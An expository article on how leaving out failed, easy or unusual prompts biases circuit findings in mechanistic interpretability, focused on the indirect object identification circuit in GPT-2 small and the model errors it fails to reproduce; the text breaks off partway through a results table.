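# How leaving out easy, failed or unusual inputs biases conclusions about how language models work

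## How inputs are chosen, and how the choice can bias a result

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Most of this work on language models starts with a narrow task and a set of prompts for it. Researchers run the model on the prompts, intervene on its internal parts, and draw a conclusion about how the model does the task. The prompts are rarely a fair sample of everything the model could be given. Researchers often leave out prompts the model gets wrong, prompts it could solve by a shortcut, or prompts whose wording doesn't fit a template, and they usually average over the rest. Sometimes this makes no difference, but sometimes the conclusion holds only for the prompts that were kept, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which is the case.

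### One prompt and the machinery behind it

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns it.

Much of the research on circuits goes back to one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards.

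Their main score was the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer (here, Mary's minus John's). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with exactly that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The difference was positive, meaning the model preferred the right name, on 99.3% of prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this metric most, partly because it cancels effects common to both names. For example, a component that raises both logits equally because a name should come next doesn't change the difference.

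GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions in the text, for example from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, which later components read. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads another's output.

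A circuit is a subset of a language model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI). In their account, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

Researchers test such a proposal by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value and seeing what changes. The crudest value is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used the component's average output over prompts of the same form with three unrelated names. A name still comes next in those prompts, but no name is the right one, so the average keeps the information that a name is due but not which name. Other researchers use the component's value on some other single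 prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, got markedly different scores for the same IOI circuit by varying such details, and concluded that the ablation partly defines the task.

Circuit faithfulness is how closely a circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour under a stated metric. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their circuit (they left the MLP layers alone), the average logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. Later work often uses a normalised version, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, write as

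faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" stands for the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Researchers normally report either version as one figure for the whole set of prompts, with no separate line for the prompts the model gets wrong.

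### How inputs drop out of view

The most visible way of choosing inputs is a filter, a rule that decides which inputs enter the analysis. MIB is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, and half of it tests claims that a model holds a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition, at a particular place. For that half, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model answers incorrectly on the original prompt or on any of the altered prompts used in the test. They report that Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, answers 65% of two-digit additions correctly, so a filter on those answers would remove about a third of the problems, before counting errors on the altered prompts.

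Researchers also filter out whole tasks. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) run each model only on tasks where its accuracy is reasonable. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) wanted to study errors, so they left out two tasks because the models made only seven errors on one and five on the other.

What a correctness filter removes depends on how "correct" is defined, and the definition varies between studies of GPT-2 small on IOI. Wang and colleagues compared two names and found 99.3% accuracy. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate freely and found 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit, reports 79.7%. Keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly could therefore mean discarding 7, 80 or 203 of every 1,000. The prompts differ somewhat between the three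 studies, so scoring may not account for all of the spread.

Researchers can go back and count the inputs that a filter discards, but the inputs that a template excludes may never be created. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, whether a price lay between two bounds. They kept the bounds between $2.50 and $7.50 apart because Alpaca made errors outside that range. This filtered the inputs by difficulty while the prompts were being written, so the finished dataset has no record of what was excluded.

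Researchers often exclude inputs without intending to. Every IOI template mentions the subject twice and the indirect object once. Wang and colleagues broke this pattern by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. With a control sentence that mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They also saw some of the circuit's heads attending to the second "Mary", which could not happen on the original prompts, and acknowledged that their analysis did not cover this.

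Inputs that stay in the dataset can also have little effect on a result if they are rare and the result is an average. Zhang and colleagues define correct agreement as how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on inputs the model gets right, and error agreement as the same rate on inputs the model gets wrong. If errors are 0.7% of the prompts, as in the original IOI data, a circuit with 100% correct agreement and 0% error agreement matches the model on 99.3% of prompts overall. That overall figure doesn't reveal that the circuit reproduces none of the model's errors.

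Averages can also hide variation among successes. Miller and colleagues computed the faithfulness of the IOI circuit prompt by prompt and found that it ranged from below zero to far above 100%, so the circuit was unfaithful on many individual prompts even though it was faithful on average. Averaging is also used earlier, to find the circuit. In the usual procedure, as Rai and colleagues describe it, an algorithm scores every connection on every example, averages each connection's scores over the dataset, and keeps the top-ranked ones. A connection that matters a great deal on 5% of the prompts and not at all on the rest will have a low average and may well be left out.

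### Why researchers filter

Researchers have some good reasons for filtering inputs, mainly that a mechanism can be studied only where the behaviour occurs. Rai and colleagues write that circuit study "is only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits", and Mueller and colleagues make much the same point. Wu and colleagues explain their price range by saying "we need behavior to explain." This seems hard to dispute for a model that cannot do the task. GPT-2 small gets 0% of MIB's additions right, so it has no addition behaviour for a circuit to explain. The argument is weaker for Gemma-2 2B, which gets 65% right, because the way it responds to addition problems includes getting about a third of them wrong.

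A second reason is that wrong answers may be noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors may cluster on inputs where the model's top two candidate answers are nearly tied. If so, a small disturbance could tip the answer either way, and there might be no separate mechanism that produces errors.

Wu and colleagues found that their hypothesis about Alpaca fit less well on prompts the model gets wrong. The hypothesis was that Alpaca checks whether a price lies between two bounds by computing two yes/no values: whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one. They copied the activations thought to carry these values from one prompt into another and counted how often the answer changed as the hypothesis predicts. The best score was 0.86 on the ordinary test set, 0.88 on prompts Alpaca answers correctly, and 0.71 on 1,000 prompts it gets wrong. Largely the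 same places in the network scored well in each case. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on the prompts it gets wrong and may narrowly miss the right output. This is plausible, and part of the drop is unavoidable, since the hypothesised procedure never makes a mistake and Alpaca does. But the random baseline is about 0.5, so the fall from 0.88 to 0.71 removes nearly half of the score's margin over chance.

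Researchers need to check for each task whether errors are noise. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), a position paper, gives the example of a model that may fail to state a fact because the fact was never in its training data or because the prompt was badly worded. These two failures presumably have different mechanisms, and a good account of factual recall should distinguish them, but a dataset of only correct answers includes neither kind of failure.

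The third reason is technical, because some metrics give misleading values, or no value, when the model is wrong or nearly undecided. Suppose a researcher measures faithfulness on each prompt separately, as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. If the full model is nearly undecided, with a difference of 0.01, and the circuit has a difference of 2, the circuit "recovers" 20,000% of the model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues found outliers of that order. At exactly zero the ratio is undefined. When the model is wrong, its difference is negative, so a circuit that strongly prefers the right name gets a negative score, while one that prefers the wrong name more strongly than the model does scores above 100%. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the differences before dividing, which gives a stable number but hides the errors in the mean. The other easy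 solution is to drop the prompts that cause the problem. Comparing the circuit's answer with the model's answer, as Zhang and colleagues do, works on every prompt.

### How large the bias is

For a filter, the size of the distortion has an exact expression. Let A = 1 if an input shows the property of interest, say that the model uses a certain mechanism on it, and A = 0 otherwise. Let C = 1 if the filter keeps the input and C = 0 if it drops it. The all-input estimate is the share of all inputs with A = 1, which is the average E[A]. The filtered estimate is the share among the kept inputs only. Since the product AC equals 1 only for inputs that are kept and also show the property, that share is E[AC] / P(C = 1). The selection gap is the filtered estimate minus the all-input estimate:

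gap = E[AC] / P(C = 1) − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A] × P(C = 1)) / P(C = 1)

= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last step holds because P(C = 1) is the average of C, so the numerator is, by definition, the covariance of A and C. The identity follows from algebra alone and holds regardless of why A and C are related. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) apply it to tests of models' written reasoning.

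Take 1,000 prompts, of which the model answers 600 correctly, and a filter that keeps only those.

| | Mechanism present | Mechanism absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct (kept) | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Model wrong (dropped) | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| All prompts | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The filtered estimate is 420/600, or 70%. The all-input estimate is 540/1,000, or 54%, so the gap is 16 percentage points. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.42 − 0.54 × 0.6 = 0.096, and 0.096 / 0.6 = 0.16.

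The same gap equals the share of inputs dropped times the difference between the rate among kept inputs and the rate among dropped ones. Here that is 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.16, as before. The gap can therefore never exceed the share of inputs dropped. If a filter removes 0.7% of IOI prompts, it cannot move a percentage by more than 0.7 points, even if the mechanism is present on every prompt it keeps and absent from every prompt it removes. So a small gap is weak evidence that a model processes the prompts it gets wrong in the same way as those it gets right. Alpaca got 15% of its prompts wrong, and its scores on right and wrong prompts differed by 0.17, which predicts a gap of about 0.026. The reported gap was only 0.02, despite the substantial difference between the two groups.

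The gap between the filtered and all-input estimates is zero if the filter drops nothing, or if the property is equally common among kept and dropped inputs. If 280 of the 400 wrong answers had shown the mechanism, both estimates would be 70%. The gap is negative if the property is more common among the dropped inputs. If 320 of the 400 had shown the mechanism, the all-input estimate would be 74%, and the filtered estimate of 70% would make the mechanism look rarer than it is.

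This calculation requires someone to have measured A on the dropped inputs. Without that measurement, the kept prompts in the example show only that the overall rate is between 42% (if none of the 400 dropped prompts show the mechanism) and 82% (if all of them do). For a template, P(C = 1) is also undefined until the researcher specifies which wider population of prompts the template represents. For an average over all inputs, the gap is zero by definition because nothing was dropped, but the 54% figure still doesn't show that the rate is 70% in one group and 30% in the other.

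The 70% figure is accurate for prompts the model answers correctly, and that may be all somebody needs if they only want to know how the model succeeds. But it would be a mistake to write "the model uses this mechanism on 70% of prompts" without adding "that it answers correctly". Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that the results of patching experiments apply only to the prompt distribution used.

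## The indirect object circuit and the errors it does not reproduce

Wang and colleagues assigned a function to each of the 26 attention heads in their IOI circuit and then tested the circuit as a whole. They did not separately test it on the prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues did, and found that the circuit gives the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong.

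### How the circuit picks a name

An attention head forms a query at its own position in the text, compares it with a key at each position it can read, and reads most from the positions whose keys match best. The 26 heads fall into seven classes. The example is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The circuit first detects that "John" occurs twice. Three duplicate-token heads do this by attending from the second "John" to the first. Four induction heads do it with the help of two previous-token heads, which copy information about "John" onto the word after its first occurrence ("went"). The induction heads then attend from the second "John" to "went". Both routes mainly pass on the position of the first "John".

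Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the final word, "to". They read from the second "John" and change the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Reversing the position signal took the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit on average. Randomising the name signal lowered the difference only to 2.45.

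Three name movers, also at the final word, then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these help the model "hedge" by making it less confident when it is wrong. The last class, eight backup name movers, normally does little of the copying. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the backups took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

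### How Wang and colleagues tested it

They found the heads by working backwards from the output, using a technique they called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, let the change pass only through chosen connections, and measured how much the average logit difference changed.

Wang and colleagues then tested the finished circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Its faithfulness was the 87% described earlier. For completeness, a circuit should respond to damage as the full model does. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K any set of heads from the circuit, then

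|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. It was small when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. When they searched for the most damaging sets, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. So they already knew that the circuit leaves out something the model can use. For minimality, they showed that every head changes the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference once a suitable set of other heads is gone.

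They also built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but the smaller circuit was easier to prove incomplete. An average score evidently isn't a good guide to how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

The main test was also more lenient than the circuit's description implies. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues specified particular connections but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. That leaves every connection between the kept heads in place, including those the circuit doesn't list.

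All three criteria use F, an average over prompts in which the rare errors count for very little.

### Agreement on successes and on errors

Zhang and colleagues fix a set of candidate answers for each prompt. They count the candidate with the highest logit in the model as the model's choice, and do the same for the circuit. When the model is wrong, the circuit counts as disagreeing if it chooses either the correct answer or a different wrong one. For IOI the candidates are the two names, so the only possible error is to choose the subject.

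They generated 100,000 test prompts from the 15 original templates, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of them. They ran each circuit on all 884 errors and on a sample of 10,000 successes, and weighted the results to account for the sampling.

They tested Wang and colleagues' manual circuit and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC goes through the model's connections and removes those that barely affect the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Edge Pruning trains a gate for each connection that ends up open or shut. They replaced activations outside the circuit with averages (mean ablation), values from another prompt (resample ablation), or constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the model's (optimal ablation).

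The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for IOI. The last column averages the two agreement rates, weighted by how common successes and errors are in the test prompts.

| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% | 90.8% |
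| | Optimal | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% | 99.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| | Resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| | Optimal | 0.869 | 99.7% | 8.1% | 98.9% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| | Resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% | 97.4% |
| | Optimal | 0.985 | 99.8% | 44.0% | 99.3% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
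| | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% | 93.0% |
| | Optimal | 0.971 | 99.2% | 15.2% | 98.5% |

For the manual circuit under mean ablation, the overall figure is

0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% = 98.8%

which looks excellent. Yet a rule that always picks the indirect object would score 99.1%, and at most two of the twelve rows do better, by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

Faithfulness is also a poor guide to how many of the model's errors a circuit reproduces. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit has a faithfulness score of 0.956 but reproduces 15.2% of the errors. Under resample ablation, its score is lower, at 0.644, but it reproduces 40.6% of them.

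### Docstrings, science questions and subtraction

IOI is an extreme case because GPT-2 small so rarely gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues also studied a four-layer model that completes docstrings, the comments that document a Python function. The model has to choose the function's next argument from 14 candidates, and it is wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts.

The manual docstring circuit has an almost perfect faithfulness of 1.017 under mean ablation. It reproduces 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors, so it gives the model's answer on about 62% of all prompts. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges has a faithfulness of only 0.651 under the same ablation, but it reproduces 65.6% of the correct answers and 69.4% of the errors, or about 67% overall. The EAP-IG circuit therefore matches the model's choices more often despite its worse faithfulness. It also reproduces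 errors slightly more often than correct answers, so a circuit found by a standard method need not favour successes.

A smaller gap between the two rates isn't always an improvement. With resample ablation, the manual docstring circuit's gap shrinks from 41.3 points to 8.2, mostly because correct agreement falls to 47.2%.

The other tests used MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues. They covered multiple-choice science questions (the Easy and Challenge versions of the ARC dataset) and subtraction, with models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Errors are much more common on these tasks. Of the 1,119 ARC-Challenge questions used to find the circuit, Gemma-2 2B gets 430 (38%) wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still reproduces 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

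### Whether the errors are just near-ties

If most errors are near-ties, a circuit could miss them without having left out anything specific to errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a success whose answer margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. The answer margin here is the difference between the model's two highest candidate logits. On IOI, they found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. If near-ties were the whole explanation, the circuit should do about equally badly on the errors and their matched successes.

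Under mean ablation, the manual indirect object identification (IOI) circuit agrees with the model on 94.9% of the matched successes and 14.8% of the matched errors. Every IOI circuit tested agrees with the model more often on the successes than on the errors, under every ablation.

Matching also helps to explain why error agreement looks higher with resample ablation. With that method, the manual circuit picks the subject on 40.0% of the matched errors, but also on 28.7% of the matched successes, where the model does not. Much of the apparent improvement seems to come from the circuit choosing the subject more often in general.

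Near-ties explain far more of the gap between correct answers and errors on the science questions. Llama-3.1 8B's ARC-Challenge circuit with 2% of the edges reproduces 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of those with margins similar to the errors'. It reproduces 54.9% of the errors, so the gap reverses. For Gemma on ARC-Easy, gaps of 15 to 21 points remain at some larger circuit sizes. The test provides little evidence for subtraction because only 20 of the 56 errors had a match.

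### Attempts to recover the errors

The model made errors on 135 of the 13,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to find IOI circuits, so one obvious remedy is to give errors more weight. They did this in a follow-up with ACDC, where errors received half of the total weight in the objective. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. On the 100,000 test prompts, the circuit would therefore reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors and about 7,600 fewer of its correct answers.

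Increasing the number of distinct errors had a similar effect. Using 500 errors and 500 successes to find the circuit raised error agreement to 44.2% and lowered correct agreement to 91.4%.

They also tried taking the ablation values from prompts the model gets wrong. The circuit then reproduced more IOI errors, but it also did so when they added a constant to the subject's logit, with about the same loss of successes. The new values may therefore only have biased the circuit towards the subject.

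Adjusting the circuit's output worked better for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge. On 169 held-out questions, a fitted correction for each answer letter raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The corrected circuit predicts the model's answers better, but the correction doesn't identify the computation that produced the wrong answers, because it is added to the circuit's output and isn't part of the model.

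### Restoring heads until the errors return

The most informative attempt put back parts of GPT-2 small that the manual IOI circuit leaves out. The search ran as follows.

1. Zhang and colleagues generated 60,000 prompts and split them by name pair, so that no pair appeared in both halves. The training half had 42,584 prompts with 463 errors, and the validation half 17,416 with 177.
2. They listed 3,574 possible additions. Each was one attention head at one kind of position, such as the indirect object or a set distance from the end.
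3. They used gradients to estimate which additions would help most, then tested the leading candidates exactly, singly and in groups, on all the training prompts.
4. They scored each enlarged circuit by its error agreement, with a penalty for size and a heavy penalty if correct agreement fell by more than half a percentage point.
5. They used the validation prompts to choose a small circuit that kept at least 90% of the best available gain, and went on deleting additions until they could remove no more. This left 63.

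They then froze the circuit and ran it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model answered wrongly. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the extended one reproduced 75.1%, a gain of 137. On the prompts the model answered correctly, agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106. Overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, so that figure alone would barely reveal the difference.

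Adding heads to a circuit means ablating less of the model, which might reproduce more of the model's errors regardless of what those heads do. Zhang and colleagues therefore built random extensions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. A typical random extension would thus produce about a quarter of the gain, and the rest depends on which heads the search chose.

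A second control tested whether the extension just favours the subject's name. The control added a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, tuned to give the same correct agreement as the extension. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Unlike a constant, the extended circuit distinguishes the prompts on which the model fails from those on which it succeeds.

The extension also increased both kinds of agreement under resampling ablation, which the search had not used. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%.

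The extension made the circuit a much less compact explanation, increasing it from 26 heads at fixed positions to 89 head-position combinations. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point the search was meant to allow. The extended circuit still does not reproduce a quarter of the errors.

### Two computations the circuit leaves out

Zhang and colleagues next looked at what the added heads do on the 137 recovered errors, and traced two effects.

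The first involves the object being given. One of their prompts is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Courtney". The added heads carry information from the object word, and this changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name. To check this, Zhang and colleagues fed only the changed S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. The circuit then made the same error as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

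They also tested the object word directly by copying each prompt and changing the object to "snack", so that "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to". They then ran the extended circuit on the original prompt, but replaced what the added heads had read from the object's position with what those heads would have read from "snack". The attention weights stayed the same, so only the content changed. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

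When they repeated the substitution and held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. So most of the object's influence passes through those heads, but a substantial part takes another path. The experiment doesn't show which property of a word like "bone" causes the errors.

The second effect begins at the position of the indirect object, which is the right name. Five first-layer heads act there and, together with later MLPs, change the key by which the name movers find the name. The ordinary name movers then read less from it, and the negative name movers read more. Putting these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while changing the keys at other positions reproduced none. Since the first effect reproduced 120 errors, either effect alone is enough to produce the error on at least 18 of the prompts.

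Both effects work through heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. These heads receive inputs that the manual circuit removes. GPT-2 small doesn't seem to have a separate error circuit for these prompts.

### Why the errors went missing

No one filtered out the errors. Wang and colleagues used all the prompts their templates produced. The three automated methods ran on every prompt in the discovery set, and their objective was to match the model's output whether or not it was correct, so in principle reproducing an error counted as much as reproducing a correct answer.

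The rarity of errors is part of the explanation. When errors are 1% of the data, a method that minimises an average can fit them poorly with little effect on that average. But the ARC-Challenge gap appeared even though errors were 38% of the data, and on IOI, giving errors half the weight raised error agreement only to 37.0%.

The choice of ablation probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues averaged over prompts that shared a template but could differ in their names, objects and places. The manual circuit keeps heads only at the second "John", the word after the first "John", and the final word. Any information about "bone" that heads computed at other positions is therefore replaced by an average over many objects. That is reasonable if the object is irrelevant to the task, as it is in the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed. But if the object causes the errors, the ablation removes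 that cause before the test measures whether the circuit reproduces them.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* provides independent evidence that the object matters. In its audit of GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects, the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. Across five random versions of the dataset, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93%. These failures aren't quite the same as the 884 errors, because the audit let the model generate freely and counted any first word other than the right name as a failure.

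The audit also shows how easily an explanation of errors can go wrong. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of more readable features. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model had confused two senses of "keys". But removing that feature did not help, as accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four of the five versions of the dataset, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure.

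Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are less worried by poor results on individual prompts because they attribute extreme faithfulness scores mostly to division by a small model score, the problem described earlier. This is a good objection to per-prompt faithfulness, including some of the worst-case divergences reported for the IOI circuit. It doesn't apply to the error-agreement result, which doesn't involve dividing by the model's score and holds on IOI after margin matching.

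They also found the most important edges for each prompt separately, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The models relied on different edges for different templates of the same task, which is a bigger problem for the manual circuit. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Averaging over templates may therefore hide differences in how a model gets prompts right, as well as in how it gets them wrong.

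For many purposes, leaving out the model's errors hardly matters. The manual circuit makes the same choice between the two names as GPT-2 small on 98.8% of all inputs and on 99.5% of the inputs the model gets right, a selection gap of 0.7 points. The omission matters if someone wants to use the circuit to find out why the model failed, because the circuit chooses the correct name on about 85% of the inputs the model gets wrong.

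### Studies that do explain particular failures

Other researchers have started from a failure and looked for its cause, in some cases with a filter in place.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B and three other models do simple sums. To reduce noise, they used only prompts the model completes correctly. They found that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" made up of many neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and makes the matching answers more likely. The circuit they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on those prompts.

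They then compared 50 correct prompts with 50 incorrect ones to see why the heuristics sometimes fail. The incorrect prompts had slightly more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of them did not cause the errors, but those neurons gave the right answer a little less total support. Weaker support could plausibly explain the errors, though the difference was slight and the sample small. The filter is a further limitation, because Nikankin and colleagues had selected neurons for their effect on correct completions. They could measure weak support for the right answer, but their method was poorly suited to finding whatever promoted the wrong one.

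Filtering was less of an obstacle in *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), which studied how four small models check a worked sum for mistakes. The study kept only pairs of prompts, one with a mistake and one without, that the model judged correctly. This removed about 40% of the pairs for the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The circuits the study found depend on "consistency heads", which check whether two numbers in the text match, not whether the sum is right.

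That finding implies that the model will accept a wrong solution if its numbers match, such as one that states 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested such prompts, and Qwen's accuracy was 12.4%. All four models could compute the right sum, but only in layers after the check had taken place. Copying information from layer 22 back into layer 1 improved Qwen's accuracy by around 81%. So a circuit found only on successes can explain failures if someone derives a prediction from it and tests that prediction on inputs where the model fails.

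Comparing near-identical prompts can also show how much a success and a failure have in common. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. The model answered correctly when the prompt was a plain statement and wrongly when it had a question-and-answer layout. Moving the layer-10 attention patterns from the plain prompt into the question-and-answer prompt fixed the error, and the reverse swap caused it. The two prompts also activated many of the same internal features, so the failure seems to come from using shared parts differently. The evidence is narrow, since only two of the five number pairs Sandoval tried showed the error and the repair worked on one. The paper is also inconsistent about how many heads the repair needs.

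Failures on other tasks may also depend on how much a model's circuits overlap. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) covers 13 models, whose median accuracy was 87.4% on sums in digits and 36.4% on the same kind of sums in English words. Models whose circuits for digits and English overlapped more did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was weaker for Spanish and not significant for Italian. With 13 models and no intervention, these results can't establish that using a different circuit causes the errors.

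Researchers can also avoid sorting answers into right and wrong. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines which of two quantities, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, a model prefers. Differences between the numbers and between the units predicted these preferences better than the true sizes did. A rule based on these differences covers both the model's mistakes and its successes.

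In *Failure by Interference*, perhaps the closest parallel to IOI, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to close the right number of brackets in a line of code. Each model had some components that reliably favoured the right answer and many more that were unreliable, and errors occurred when the unreliable ones outweighed the reliable ones. Increasing the contribution of the reliable components raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% in some models. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. As a circuit, that head would outperform the model and reproduce almost none of its errors.

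## Ordinary prompts on which published circuits diverge from the model

The manual IOI circuit fails to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors, and it also diverges from the model on some prompts that the model gets right. Nobody excluded these prompts, which come from the same templates as the others, but averaging over the whole set hides them. Most of the evidence for this dates from 2024. Work from October 2026 also found that a faithfulness score can rank the worse of two circuits higher.

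### The worst of a million pairs

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits to find the prompts on which they do worst. These were the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit and a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit is for prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any two-digit number above 94 is correct.

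For each task, they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones (for IOI, sentences with three unrelated names) and paired every ordinary prompt with every corrupted one, for a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt, and compared the circuit's output with the full model's.

Their measure was the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t, then

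KL = Σ M(t) × log(M(t) / C(t))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows when the circuit gives a low probability to tokens that are likely under the model. If the model is practically certain of one name, a KL of 5 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 1 in 150. The logit difference compares only two names, so it can miss a circuit that prefers "them" to either. KL also avoids the division problem that Wu and colleagues identified in per-prompt faithfulness.

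The free pairing was a harder test than the circuits' original one. In the original IOI data, a corrupted prompt kept the ordinary prompt's place and object and changed only the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore ran a second million pairs matched this way.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
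| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
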